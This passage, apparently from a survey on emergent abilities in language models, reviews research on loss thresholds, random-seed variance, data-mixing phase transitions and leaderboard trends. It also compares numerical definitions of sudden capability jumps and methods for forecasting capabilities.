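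This reply abandons the claim that abilities appear suddenly and relies on the claim that they are unpredictable. It would also make every ability count as emergent, because performance on any task is flat at chance if the plot starts with small enough models. Wei concedes that a model with one or two parameters can do nothing, and mentions the linguist Tal Linzen's suggestion that a claim of emergence should specify the starting model size.

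### Plotting scores against loss

Researchers can fill the gaps between points on a plot without training more models by testing checkpoints saved during training. Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, which gave them about 60 to 70 points per model. They plotted scores on twelve tasks, six in each language, against the model's loss on its training text.

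When Du and colleagues plotted scores against loss, the three models fell on the same curve. A small model that had trained for a long time scored about as well as a large one that had reached the same loss sooner. When they plotted the same scores against compute, the models formed separate curves on most tasks. A checkpoint from the middle of a run can differ from a finished model, because developers make smaller adjustments to the parameters towards the end of training. Du and colleagues therefore trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens. These models' scores also largely agreed with one another.

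Eight of the twelve tasks improved from the beginning. Scores on the other four stayed at chance until loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then climbed. Those four were MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

Two of these tasks ask for a letter and two for a written-out number, so learning to answer with a letter cannot explain all four thresholds. It is a doubtful explanation even for MMLU, because performance on RACE, a reading test with a similar prompt format, improved from the start. Du and colleagues suggest that MMLU is harder, since it requires knowledge from school and university courses, while RACE supplies the article that contains the answer.

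To test whether the scoring rule had created the threshold, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability of the right option and by the Brier score. The probability stayed flat until the same loss. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this did not reflect any gain in knowledge. A model that ignores the question and always gives option A a probability of 1 gets a Brier score of 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, or 1.5 on average. One that always gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75. Moving from 1.5 to 0.75 therefore means becoming less overconfident without knowing more, and the models went below 0.75 only after the threshold.

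Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the BIG-Bench tasks on which Schaeffer and colleagues had made LaMDA's jumps disappear. If Schaeffer and colleagues divided the Brier score by the number of options, as the values suggest, only the largest LaMDA model did better than uniform guessing. The smooth curve for models that did worse than uniform guessing would not be evidence of growing ability. For GSM8K, however, Du and colleagues report only exact match, so the scoring rule may still explain part of the threshold on the two mathematics tasks.

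They propose a new definition: an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. With chance level set to 0,

performance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where L is loss, η is the threshold, and f rises as loss falls. This explains why the threshold in parameters differs between model families. With the amount of training data fixed, loss depends on the number of parameters N roughly as

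L(N) = F + (N₀/N)ᵇ

where F is the loss that would remain in an infinitely large model, and N₀ and b are constants. Loss drops below η once N exceeds N₀ · (η − F)^(−1/b). Take N₀ = 1 billion, b = 0.3 and η = 2.2. If F is 1.8, the ability appears at 21 billion parameters. If more training data lowers F to 1.7, it appears at 10 billion. The threshold in loss has not moved, but someone who plots scores against parameters would see the ability arrive in a model half the size.

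The definition doesn't require a jump, since the function f can start at zero and rise arbitrarily slowly. Du and colleagues describe the climb on their four tasks as gradual. The bend they found in the curve supports the claim that nobody could have predicted the rise from the flat part, but not the claim that the ability came all at once. How steep the climb looks also depends on the axis. With F at 1.7 in the formula above, going from 1 to 10 billion parameters lowers the loss by 0.50, the next tenfold increase lowers it by 0.25, and the one after that by 0.13. Equal distances on a loss axis therefore represent larger and larger increases in scale as loss falls, so a rise at low loss looks steeper than it would on a logarithmic axis of model size.

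The definition also does not explain why an ability should begin at a particular loss, or why exams and word problems in two languages should share the same threshold. Du and colleagues compare the threshold to grokking, in which a small network suddenly begins to solve new examples long after it has memorized its training examples, but they do not test the comparison. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to their own models, because loss depends on the text and on how the developer divides it into tokens. For example, a model that predicts a word as two tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a loss of 0.69 per token. If the same word were a single token with the same overall probability of 0.25, the loss would be 1.39, although the prediction would be equally good.

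Models with nearly equal loss can also differ in ability when their training data differ, as the two versions of Llama 2 trained on Basque did. The other evidence that Du and colleagues cite, from the LLaMA and Pythia families, confirms that loss tracks scores on several easier tasks. It doesn't test the threshold, because even the largest Pythia model stayed at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and Meta has not published the LLaMA checkpoints needed for the test. The evidence for a shared threshold therefore comes from only three training runs, one for each model size.

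### What one run per size can hide

Repeating a training run with a different random seed changes the starting weights and the order of the data, and so produces a slightly different model. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters near a jump in performance. They trained small models to count or to add, using 250 seeds per model size for counting and 200 for addition. The counting models were trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and then had to produce a sequence of 60. The addition models were trained on sums of up to 35 digits and tested on sums of 40, writing the answer from the last digit to the first.

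At many model sizes, the runs split into two groups: those that had learned a procedure that worked on longer problems and those that had not, with few in between. More runs succeeded as models grew. Zhao and colleagues could therefore choose one seed whose curve had very high breakthroughness and another whose curve was nearly straight, even though the data and settings were the same. Using the same seed at every size does not make the points comparable, because a seed produces unrelated starting weights in models of different sizes.

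A made-up example shows how a jump can come out of gradual change. Failed runs score 2%, successful ones score 90%, and the chance of success rises with size:

| Size | Chance of success | Average over many runs | One run per size | One run per size, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 10% | 11% | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 25% | 24% | 2% | 90% |
| 4 | 45% | 42% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 65% | 59% | 90% | 90% |
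| 6 | 85% | 77% | 90% | 90% |
| 7 | 95% | 86% | 90% | 90% |

The average never rises by more than 18 points between neighbouring sizes, but a researcher with one run per size has a 54% chance of seeing a single clean jump of 88 points. The jump comes most often between sizes 4 and 5, but quite possibly one step earlier or later. Nearly all the other possible curves rise, fall and rise again. Zhao and colleagues point out that some BIG-Bench curves do this.

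Zhao and colleagues' experiments did show an abrupt change, but at a smaller model size than a single curve would suggest. In the addition task, highly successful runs first appeared when models went from two layers to three. In the counting task, one-layer models handled sequences of the training length almost perfectly but failed on longer ones at every width tested. They interpret the change as marking the minimum capacity for the skill. Success becomes possible at that size, but it may not become the usual outcome until models are considerably larger. A single failed run is therefore poor evidence that a size is too small. If each run has a one-in-ten chance of success, ten runs will all fail about 35% of the time.

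Exact match could have created the two groups by turning small differences into all-or-nothing scores. To check, Zhao and colleagues used a measure with no threshold, taking the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer and averaging it over the answers. An average over all tokens would have hidden the rare errors that make a long sum wrong. The runs still formed clusters, though in the counting task the failing group was more spread out than under exact match.

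For language models they needed a method that took less compute. They took Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and continued training it on a mix of news text and MMLU practice questions, with 80 different resets for each mix. When 5% of the text was MMLU questions, most models scored near 0%. At 10%, one group scored near 0% and the other scored 25% or higher. Above 20%, every model scored around chance or better. The version with 1.5 billion parameters already reached that level reliably with the 10% mix.

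The split at 10% also appeared in the loss on MMLU. Zhao and colleagues applied the dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs from the closest distribution with a single peak. The p-value was below 0.001, so a distribution with one peak would very rarely produce results like these. But the loss on the training text had a single, nearly symmetrical peak.

The successful Qwen models had learned only a modest amount. They differed from the unsuccessful ones mainly in having relearned to answer with a valid letter, and only those scoring well above chance had also recovered some knowledge.

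A third experiment shows more clearly why results in the middle can be rare. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two rules: move the first auxiliary verb, or move the main one. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" and the second gives the correct "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" Most six-layer models scored 100% on such sentences and some scored 0%, because each followed one rule consistently. Three-layer models clustered around 70% and followed neither rule consistently.

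The same mechanism can make average performance fall with scale. In the counting task, the average score first dropped and then recovered as models became wider. The average among successful runs kept improving, so the drop came only from a lower chance of success. Wei cites curves that decline over several sizes and then rise sharply as especially good examples of emergence, and doubts that a different metric or plot would make them look smooth. Many runs at each size might show that some of these curves reflect a changing chance of success.

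All this evidence comes from small or artificial cases. Each of the counting and addition models trained within hours on a single graphics processor. The Qwen models share almost all their starting weights, so they are not as independent as separate training runs, and resetting two layers damages a model in a way that ordinary training does not. Nobody has trained a model of GPT-3's size 80 times. GPT-3's addition results also do not look like draws from two extreme groups, since the 13-billion-parameter model scored 8% and the scores on sums of different lengths rose in an orderly way. Luck is a more promising explanation for isolated jumps and for curves that go up and down.

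### Jumps that come from competition for capacity

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), Gu, Lyu and colleagues produced sharp transitions and could work out their cause. They invented 320,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, and mixed their biographies into ordinary web text. They then trained Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens of the mix and asked them to complete sentences about these people. When the share of biographies was fixed, small models recalled almost nothing, but above a certain size, accuracy rose rapidly to more than 60%. With a larger share of biographies, smaller models could learn them.

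Accuracy also depended on a threshold in the share of training text made up of biographies. Models with 70 million parameters scored near zero at shares up to 25% and improved steadily above 30%. In a test with 410 million parameters and four times as many people, accuracy was near zero at a 30% share and reached 80% at 40%. More training hardly helped below the threshold. At a 20% share, a 70-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing even after about 3,000 passes over each biography. The transitions also appeared in validation loss, the loss on text held back from training, so scoring by exact match did not create them.

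Gu and colleagues explain this by treating a model as a container of limited capacity. Training fills it with whatever lowers the total loss most. Let r be the share of biographies. Then

value of one more unit of capacity for biographies = r · v

value of one more unit for web text = (1 − r) · w(m)

Here v is constant, because every biography is equally common and equally valuable. But w(m) falls as the capacity m devoted to web text grows, since a model learns the most useful patterns first. Suppose v is 20, and the first five units of web text are worth 10, 8, 6.5, 5.5 and 4.5. With r = 0.2, a unit of biographies is worth 4, and the units of web text are worth 8, 6.4, 5.2, 4.4 and 3.6. A model with four units of capacity therefore stores no biographies. The fifth unit and every later one go to biographies until the model has stored them all. With r = 0.3, a unit of biographies is worth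 6 and the second unit of web text only 5.6, so the threshold drops from four units to one.

The threshold lies where the two values are equal, at r/(1 − r) = w(M)/v for a model of total capacity M. If loss on web text follows a power law in capacity, w does too, and the critical share falls as a power of model size. Gu and colleagues confirmed such a power law on their biographies and on facts from Wikipedia. The transition is abrupt, but it can be forecast by measuring where it occurs in several smaller models, though not by simply extending their flat scores.

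The effect is not confined to memorized facts. When they replaced every document about slopes in a mathematical corpus with worked examples of calculating the slope between two points, they found similar thresholds for that skill in model size and in the share of the data. How often this happens in ordinary training is unclear. The shares they tested were typically 10 to 45%, far larger than those of real knowledge sources. Wikipedia, they note, supplies less than 0.1% of OLMo 2's training tokens. Larger models have lower critical shares, so the mechanism could still operate at such small shares, but the main experiments do not test them.

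### Thousands of models and no sharp transition

Data from public leaderboards show a very different pattern. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang (2025) of 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the twelve curves showed the sharp transition that the 2022 survey had described. Scores changed continuously with model size, sometimes in waves. Beyond about 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and 84 billion on the harder ones, further gains became unpredictable, and scores declined on three of the harder benchmarks.

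Sun, Wang and Søgaard (2024) explain the method in *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs*, an earlier version of the study. They fitted a smooth curve to the logarithm of the score against the logarithm of the parameter count, with a separate upward or downward shift for each architecture. The shift can account for Llama models scoring higher overall than GPT-2 models, but not for their abilities beginning at different sizes. A smooth curve also tends to round off a sudden jump in score.

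The sample blurs transitions further. Parameter count is the only measure of scale, so models of the same size share a position on the axis regardless of how much text they were trained on. Of the 1,186 models, 63% are fine-tuned versions, meaning existing models given some extra training, and 54% use the Llama architecture, so many points are variations on a few original models. Four-fifths of the models have fewer than 13 billion parameters, and the rest range up to 180 billion. The sparse data at larger sizes may explain part of the unpredictability there.

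Sun and colleagues conclude that the curves have no flat initial stage, but they also report that MMLU scores did not rise until about the twentieth percentile of model size, or 1.3 billion parameters. That curve fits the older description, a flat stage followed by an increase, better than it fits their conclusion. The leaderboard data are good evidence that typical scores rise gradually across published models, but they cannot rule out jumps within a family that keeps its data and training method fixed.

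### How the results fit together

At any point on the horizontal axis, an average over models combines those that have an ability with those that lack it:

average = (share with the ability) · (their score) + (share without it) · (chance level)

Average performance jumps only if many models acquire the ability at nearly the same point. Gu and colleagues kept the data mix and training length fixed so that this would happen, and their transitions were sharp. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, chance spread the successes over several model sizes, so the average rose more gradually than single curves did. Models on a leaderboard also differ in data, training length and design. If half of the model families gained an ability at 3 billion parameters and the other half at 30 billion, each family's curve would jump, but a smooth curve through all the models would climb slowly over that tenfold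 range. Plotting against loss instead lines up models that reached the same loss by different routes, which is why Du and colleagues found one threshold where plotting against parameter count would have shown several.

Du and colleagues conclude that models with the same loss perform the same, but the Qwen models of Zhao and colleagues formed one cluster by training loss and more than one by performance on MMLU. Du and colleagues trained only one model per size, so they could not have detected a split between seeds. But if luck had mattered much, their three models would probably have risen above chance at different losses, and they did not. A likely reason for the disagreement is that the Qwen models split only when MMLU questions were scarce. When there were more questions, all 80 runs succeeded, and models trained on trillions of tokens may likewise have enough examples of most common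 skills. Luck would then matter mainly for skills that are rare in the training data or only just within a model's capacity.

A developer about to train one large model cannot rely on a smooth average over other people's models, because the new model will have one data mix and one seed. The most informative evidence would come from several runs at each of many closely spaced sizes, with the data held fixed. Nobody can afford that at the largest scales, so a jump between two flagship models usually has at least three possible explanations: a threshold in the training process, gradual improvement across the untested sizes between them, or a lucky run.

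## Numerical definitions of a sudden change, and their rivals

Researchers must show that a curve contains a jump before they can explain it. Wei and colleagues judged this by eye, while the BIG-Bench paper proposed two formulas. Schaeffer and colleagues later used one of the formulas in arguing that most jumps come from the scoring, and Zhao and colleagues used both to show how jumps vary with the random seed.

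### Breakthroughness and linearity

Put the models in order of scale and call their scores y₁, y₂ and so on. Zhao and colleagues write the formulas as

breakthroughness = I / √median((yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²)

linearity = I / √mean((yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²)

where I is the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest comes from a smaller model than the lowest. The formulas differ only in how they define a typical step between neighbouring models. One huge step greatly increases the mean of the squares but hardly affects their median, so a curve with a single jump has high breakthroughness and low linearity.

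The earlier example of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90% has a breakthroughness of 8.5. Its steps are 5, 10 and 70 points, so the mean square is 1,675, the root of that is 41, and linearity is about 2.1. Testing more models changes both numbers:

| Scores (%) | Breakthroughness | Linearity | Highest possible linearity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 10, 20, 90 | 8.5 | 2.1 | 3 |
| 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 90 | 17 | 2.7 | 5 |
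| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 90 | undefined | 3.2 | 7 |
| 5, 10, 20, 40, 65, 90 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 5 |

Adding two small models that also score 5% doubles breakthroughness, even though their scores add no information about the rise. With two more such models, the median step is zero and the formula divides by zero. Adding only two models, with scores between 20% and 90%, halves breakthroughness instead. Breakthroughness therefore depends on which models researchers train and test.

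The last column shows the linearity of a perfectly straight line, which equals its number of steps. Its breakthroughness is the same, so a long series of steady gains scores high on both measures. If Du and colleagues had found a straight line through 65 checkpoints, its breakthroughness would have been 64. Dividing breakthroughness by linearity removes this effect. The ratio is 1 for any straight line, 4.1 for the first curve in the table and 0.9 for the last.

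Neither formula uses the distance between models on the horizontal axis. The step from Gopher's 7.1-billion-parameter version to its 280-billion-parameter version counts the same as a step between two models that differ by a factor of two. The absolute size of the rise doesn't matter either, because multiplying every score by the same number leaves both results unchanged. For example, scores of 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.9% also have a breakthroughness of 8.5.

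These weaknesses matter less when the curves come from the same test and cover the same model sizes. Zhao and colleagues used the formulas this way to rank seeds, which required no cut-off.

### The disputed cut-off

Berti and colleagues attribute a cut-off of 100 to Schaeffer and colleagues. They consider it too strict and suggest that values between 20 and 100 might also qualify. But when Schaeffer and colleagues describe their count of BIG-Bench metrics, they give the formula without a cut-off and write only that a score "suggests" emergence.

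A cut-off of 100 would be strict. If scores rise by 85 points, the typical step must be below 0.85 points. Small tests could hardly ever meet this condition. On a test of 100 questions, each marked right or wrong, a step is either zero or at least one point. A curve with an odd number of steps therefore has a breakthroughness of at most 100, or an undefined one if the typical step is zero. On a 32-question task, the limit is 32.

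The proposal from Berti and colleagues has its own problem, because their example of a jump, the curve with a breakthroughness of 8.5, also falls far below 20. A cut-off low enough to include this curve would also include a straight line through ten models, which has a breakthroughness of 9. No single cut-off can work for curves with different numbers of models.

### Fitting a curve instead of measuring steps

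Wei and colleagues describe emergence as performance that is near chance up to some scale and well above it afterwards. This description avoids this problem because it does not depend on the size of a typical step. *Agentic Large Language Models* still defines emergence in nearly the same words. Choosing two numbers turns the description into a rule, for example that scores must start within 5 points of chance and later be at least 20 points above it. But such a rule doesn't consider speed, so a slow climb from 25% to 45% over six models would pass.

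Another approach is to fit a formula to all the scores and look for a bend. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that joins several power laws smoothly:

y = a + b · x⁻ᶜ⁰ · Πᵢ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ · fᵢ)

Here x is scale and y is a measure of performance such as the error rate. The product Π has one factor for each break, a point where one power law gives way to the next. Break i occurs at scale dᵢ, cᵢ is the change in slope, and fᵢ sets how gradual the change is. With no breaks, the formula reduces to an ordinary scaling law, a + b · x⁻ᶜ⁰, where a is the limit that performance approaches as scale grows. If a model starts by guessing at random, c₀ is 0 and the curve begins flat.

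Suppose the error rate starts at 100%, can fall to zero, and has one break at 10 billion parameters with c₁ = 1. If f₁ is 1, accuracy is 9% at 1 billion parameters, 50% at 10 billion and 91% at 100 billion. If f₁ is 0.2, accuracy at those sizes is 0%, 13% and 90%. Both curves break at the same point, but the second looks much more like the classic picture of emergence.

Caballero and colleagues define "emergent", "breakthrough" and "phase transition" as any curve with at least one break, however gentle. They note that this covers practically every plot in their paper. It also covers any ability that begins at chance, since the curve must bend to leave the flat part. They describe a large c with a small f as the most extreme case. A narrower definition could require both, but they do not set limits for either.

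The formula can express shapes that simpler laws cannot. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) makes the same point about curves that stay near their starting value before they follow a power law. But Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that, with enough segments, their formula can fit any smooth curve. They suggest setting aside the largest few models used for fitting and choosing the number of breaks that best predicts those models' scores. Each break adds three constants, so a curve with one break has six. Eight GPT-3 models, seven for fitting and one for checking, were enough for some tasks, but for many others chance variation between runs was too large.

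Their own example of a sharp break is four-digit addition. They trained a small one-layer network on between 144 and 1,008 sums and averaged more than 1,000 runs for each amount of data. The slope changed at about 415 sums. However, the fit gave accurate forecasts only when it included points from 720 sums or more. Even in a simulation without noise, it needed points up to 415. Data from before a sharp break may therefore show almost no sign of it, even if the break is clear afterward.

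A sigmoid, the S-shaped curve behind the logistic model of test scores, has no breaks in its formula and no sharp corners. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits one to benchmark scores as a function of models' general capability. It also tries a straight line cut off at 0 and 1, which has two sharp corners even though it may describe the same scores. A sigmoid can still test for suddenness if someone limits its width, for example by requiring that the middle 80% of the rise take less than a tenfold increase in scale.

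Statisticians also use change-point tests. In a simple one, they fit one straight line to all the points, then try every way of splitting the points into two groups with a line for each. If the best split reduces the error by more than chance would, they conclude that the trend changed there. They have to correct for the number of splits they tried, because the best of many will look good by luck. As Berti and colleagues describe it, Sun and Wang's analysis of leaderboard models was not a change-point test, because it did not compare a curve with a break against one without.

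### Years of progress at once

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measures jumps in time rather than scale. It wanted to know how often technologies leap ahead of their past trends. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* calculates the size of a leap as

discontinuity = (new value − last value) / past yearly rate − years since the last value

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity as the years of progress made at the previous rate, minus the years that actually passed. For example, if a technology has improved by 2 units a year and then goes from 600 to 800 units in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it exceeds 10 years and large if it exceeds 100. It requires at least two earlier data points, and it calls the discontinuity "robust" if a researcher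 then judges that the new point clearly departs from an established trend.

In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), AI Impacts found 88 substantial discontinuities in 38 trends but judged only 20 of them robust. The group had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the true frequency is probably lower. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive. The ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 contained no discontinuity above ten years. AlexNet, the neural network that won a well-known image-recognition contest in 2012, was not a discontinuity of that size either, although only two earlier years of results were available for comparison.

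The size of a jump depends on the shape assumed for the past trend. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if growth had been hyperbolic (the growth rate itself kept rising). Assuming hyperbolic growth also removes all the discontinuities in the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships.

AI Impacts also distinguishes a single leap from a trend break, which is a lasting change of pace. The 1987 discovery of one superconducting material was both. It raised the maximum temperature for superconductivity by 140 years' worth of progress at the previous rate, and the record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.4.

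The ten-year threshold works better for ships and bridges than for AI benchmarks. If scores have been rising by ten points a year, a ten-year discontinuity requires a jump of more than 100 points, which is impossible on a percentage scale. If scores have been flat, the past rate is zero, and even a one-point gain counts as infinitely many years of past progress. Breakthroughness has the same problem when the typical step is zero.

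### The same scores under seven rules

To compare the definitions, suppose that eight models take a test with four options per question. Each uses four times as much training compute as the one before, and the developer releases one a year. They score 25, 25, 25, 26, 29, 45, 80 and 96%. Rounded to whole numbers, the scores follow a smooth formula:

score = 100 − 75 / (1 + (C/2048)^1.44)

where C is a model's compute as a multiple of the smallest model's. The table applies seven rules to all eight models, and then to the second, fourth, sixth and eighth alone, as if nobody had trained the others.

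| Rule for a sudden or emergent ability | All eight models | Every second model |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 points of chance, later at least 20 above it | Yes | Yes |
| Breakthroughness above 100 | No (24) | No (3.7) |
| Breakthroughness above 20 | Yes (24) | No (3.7) |
| At least one break in a fitted scaling law | Yes | Too few models |
| Sigmoid with the middle 80% of its rise in less than a tenfold range | No (21-fold) | No (about 23-fold) |
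| Change-point test against a single straight line | Yes (after the fifth model) | Too few models |
| More than ten years of progress at once | Yes (15 years) | Yes (36 years) |

Keeping only every second model increases the largest step from 35 to 51 points, so the curve looks more abrupt. But breakthroughness falls from 24 to 3.7, because most of the flat part is gone and the typical step is now 19 points. The sigmoid's width hardly changes, because it describes the fitted curve and not the gaps between the models. This stability is an advantage only if the scores follow a sigmoid.

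The broken scaling law and sigmoid rules give different results for a curve that fits both exactly. If the error rate follows the formula above, 75 / (1 + (C/2048)^1.44), it is a broken scaling law with one break, at 2,048 times the smallest model's compute. Plotted on a logarithmic axis, it is also a sigmoid, which has no break. The results differ because the first rule tests whether the curve bends at all, while the second measures how quickly it rises.

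The change-point test has a similar limitation. Splitting the eight scores after the fifth model removes 96% of the squared error left by a single straight line. An improvement this large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, even after correcting for the five possible splits. This is strong evidence against a straight line, but it isn't evidence of a sudden change, because the formula that generated the scores doesn't contain one. If the test used the sigmoid as its baseline instead of a straight line, the only error left to remove would be from rounding.

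By the years-of-progress measure, the sixth model is the discontinuity. Scores had risen by one point a year since the first model, so a gain of 16 points in one year puts the sixth 15 years ahead of the trend. The seventh model gains 35 points, but the past rate has by then risen to four points a year, so it is less than eight years ahead. If the developer had released a model every six months, the sixth would have been only 7.5 years ahead with the same score and would have missed the threshold.

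### Why a curve may not settle the matter

Krakauer and colleagues reject all such rules as tests of emergence. In complex systems research, their field, a system has emergent properties if a simpler description can predict its behaviour without the details of its parts. For example, a physicist can describe flowing water by its mass, pressure and other bulk properties, without following each molecule. Such a description does not require an abrupt change, so a smooth curve cannot rule out emergence.

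An abrupt curve doesn't prove emergence either. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a computer program that works only when its last piece is in place. Its performance jumps when a programmer adds that piece, but nobody would call the result emergent. They also question the comparison with phase transitions in physics. Temperature is a single quantity, while the "scale" of a language model stands for billions of interdependent parameters or a vast body of human text. Training adjusts every part of the network to its data, so an ability may simply be a direct result of that training.

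They write that the term typically applies when at least some of five conditions hold:

- Scaling: adding more components produces a new internal organization that has a simpler description.
- Criticality: a rapid or discontinuous change, such as a phase transition, produces such an organization.
- Compression: the system forms compressed internal representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
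- Novel bases: the system develops a small internal "alphabet" from which it builds up the patterns in its data.
- Generalization: abilities gained on one task help with different tasks.

For language models, they require researchers, at a minimum, to find a few internal variables that explain or predict the behaviour without reference to individual weights. For example, a network doing addition might store the carried digit in one internal variable. Researchers could change that variable and check whether the next digit of the answer changed by one. If a description in terms of digits and carries predicted the network's answers to new sums, including its mistakes, the ability would be a good candidate for emergence. The ability would not be a good candidate if the network used hundreds of unrelated tricks for different ranges of numbers, even if its accuracy had jumped from 8% to 80%.

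By this standard, some of the sharpest transitions are poor candidates for emergence. The networks that Gu and colleagues trained on invented biographies began to recall them abruptly, but memorizing separate facts does not obviously give a network a simpler description. OthelloGPT, a network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, is a better candidate. It formed an internal representation of the board without any increase in scale. Krakauer and colleagues remain unconvinced, because another study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics" and there was only weak evidence that the network used it to choose legal moves. They are more impressed by unpublished work on an image-recognition network, in which a change in the error curve coincided with a reorganization of the network's weights.

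Berti and colleagues adopt this standard and turn it into three questions: whether a simple internal mechanism tracks the ability, whether interfering with the mechanism changes the behaviour, and whether the mechanism can explain the ability without the details of the weights. Researchers have begun to collect such evidence for a handful of abilities, but most of the 137 on Wei's list remain untested.

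The standard therefore takes a lot of work to apply. It also has no numerical cut-off, since Krakauer and colleagues don't specify how simple a description has to be or how accurately it has to predict. They concede that they have no theory of which tasks require a reorganization inside the network and which a larger model could master without one. Nor does the standard measure whether an ability is dangerous. A model that finds software flaws through a thousand unrelated tricks would not meet it but would still be dangerous.

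The philosopher Vladimír Havlík agrees that arguments about metrics and loss thresholds miss what emergence is, but he draws the opposite conclusion about neural networks. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), he argues that they show genuine emergence, because abilities belong to the network as a whole and nobody can derive them from the simple arithmetic of single neurons. He also points to their extreme sensitivity. In one experiment, changing a single starting weight by about one part in ten billion affected training as much as replacing all the weights with new random values.

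The two positions differ mainly over what must be shown to establish emergence. Havlík requires only that the behaviour of the whole cannot be worked out from the parts, while Krakauer and colleagues require a simpler description that replaces them. Havlík's criterion would make almost every ability of a large network emergent, including those that improve steadily, so it cannot distinguish one scaling curve from another. Sensitivity to starting weights is also weak evidence for a higher level of organization, since a system can be unpredictable in detail without having a simpler description.

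## What it takes to say that a capability was predictable

Wei and colleagues called emergent abilities unpredictable because nobody could have extrapolated them from smaller models' scores. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), many readers took this as evidence that nobody could forecast them at all. That is a much stronger claim, because a forecaster may have evidence besides those scores, or may need only a rough answer.

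### What a forecast has to specify

A forecaster can try to predict a capability from smaller models' scores on the same task, loss, scores on other tasks, the early part of the same training run, or measurements from inside the network. These become available at different times. A developer can test small models before paying to train a large one, but can get the large model's early scores only after its training begins.

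Forecasters may also be predicting whether a model of a given size will have an ability, at what scale the ability will appear, or how well a given model will do. Someone who predicted in 2020 that the largest GPT-3 model would get 40% of three-digit sums right would have been right that it could add, but would have underestimated its score by 40 points.

The size of a forecasting error depends on how it is expressed. If a forecaster predicts 90% accuracy and the model reaches 95%, the forecast is off by five percentage points. That is about 5% of the model's accuracy but 100% of its error rate. Researchers use both conventions.

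A forecast's error should also be compared with that of a baseline. Scores often change little over the rest of a training run, so a forecast that repeats the latest score can be hard to beat. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, as forecasters of training runs. When they forecast one run at a time, none of them improved on the latest value across all sources of data. They predicted gains on stretches where the scores stayed flat.

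### Why a smooth curve is not a forecast

A smooth formula fits the scores of the eight invented models used earlier to compare definitions of a jump. But someone with only the first four scores could have drawn any of the curves below. They all have the form score = 100 − 75 / (1 + (C/d)ᵉ), where C is compute, and differ only in the values of d and e.

| Curve | First four models | Fifth | Sixth | Seventh |
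|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 8,000, e = 1 | 25, 25, 25, 26% | 27% | 34% | 50% |
| d = 2,048, e = 1.44 (the true curve) | 25, 25, 25, 26% | 29% | 45% | 80% |
| d = 300, e = 3 | 25, 25, 25, 26% | 54% | 98% | 100% |

All three curves are smooth and agree on every score the forecaster has seen, but their predictions for the sixth model differ by up to 64 points. More precise scores would help tell the curves apart, but their predictions for the fourth model are 25.6, 25.5 and 25.7%, a spread of only 0.2 points. Measuring a score near 25% with a standard error of 0.05 points takes about 750,000 questions.

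Researchers can test a forecasting method by fitting it only to smaller models and comparing its forecast with the largest models' scores. This is much better evidence of predictability than a curve fitted to all the data. However, researchers may try several versions of the method and favour the one that best matches the largest models' scores. Publishing the forecast before the results exist prevents this.

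*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) adds that an early warning should come with a margin of error and a known lead time. Researchers should also measure how often the warning goes off in training runs where the ability never appears.

### Sampling until the model succeeds

When guessing almost never works, as in programming, testers can measure very low success rates by letting a model try many times. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, call their version PassUntil. For each question, the model writes answers until r of them pass an automatic check, where r can be as low as 1 or 2. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. A limit on attempts, such as 100,000, keeps the test from running forever.

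Estimates from so few successes are rough and tend to be too high. If the true rate is 0.1% and r is 1, the average estimate is about 0.7%, because a lucky early success raises the estimate a lot. With r = 2, the average is about 0.2%. The overestimate is proportionally larger for weak models, so it can make the curve look flatter than it is.

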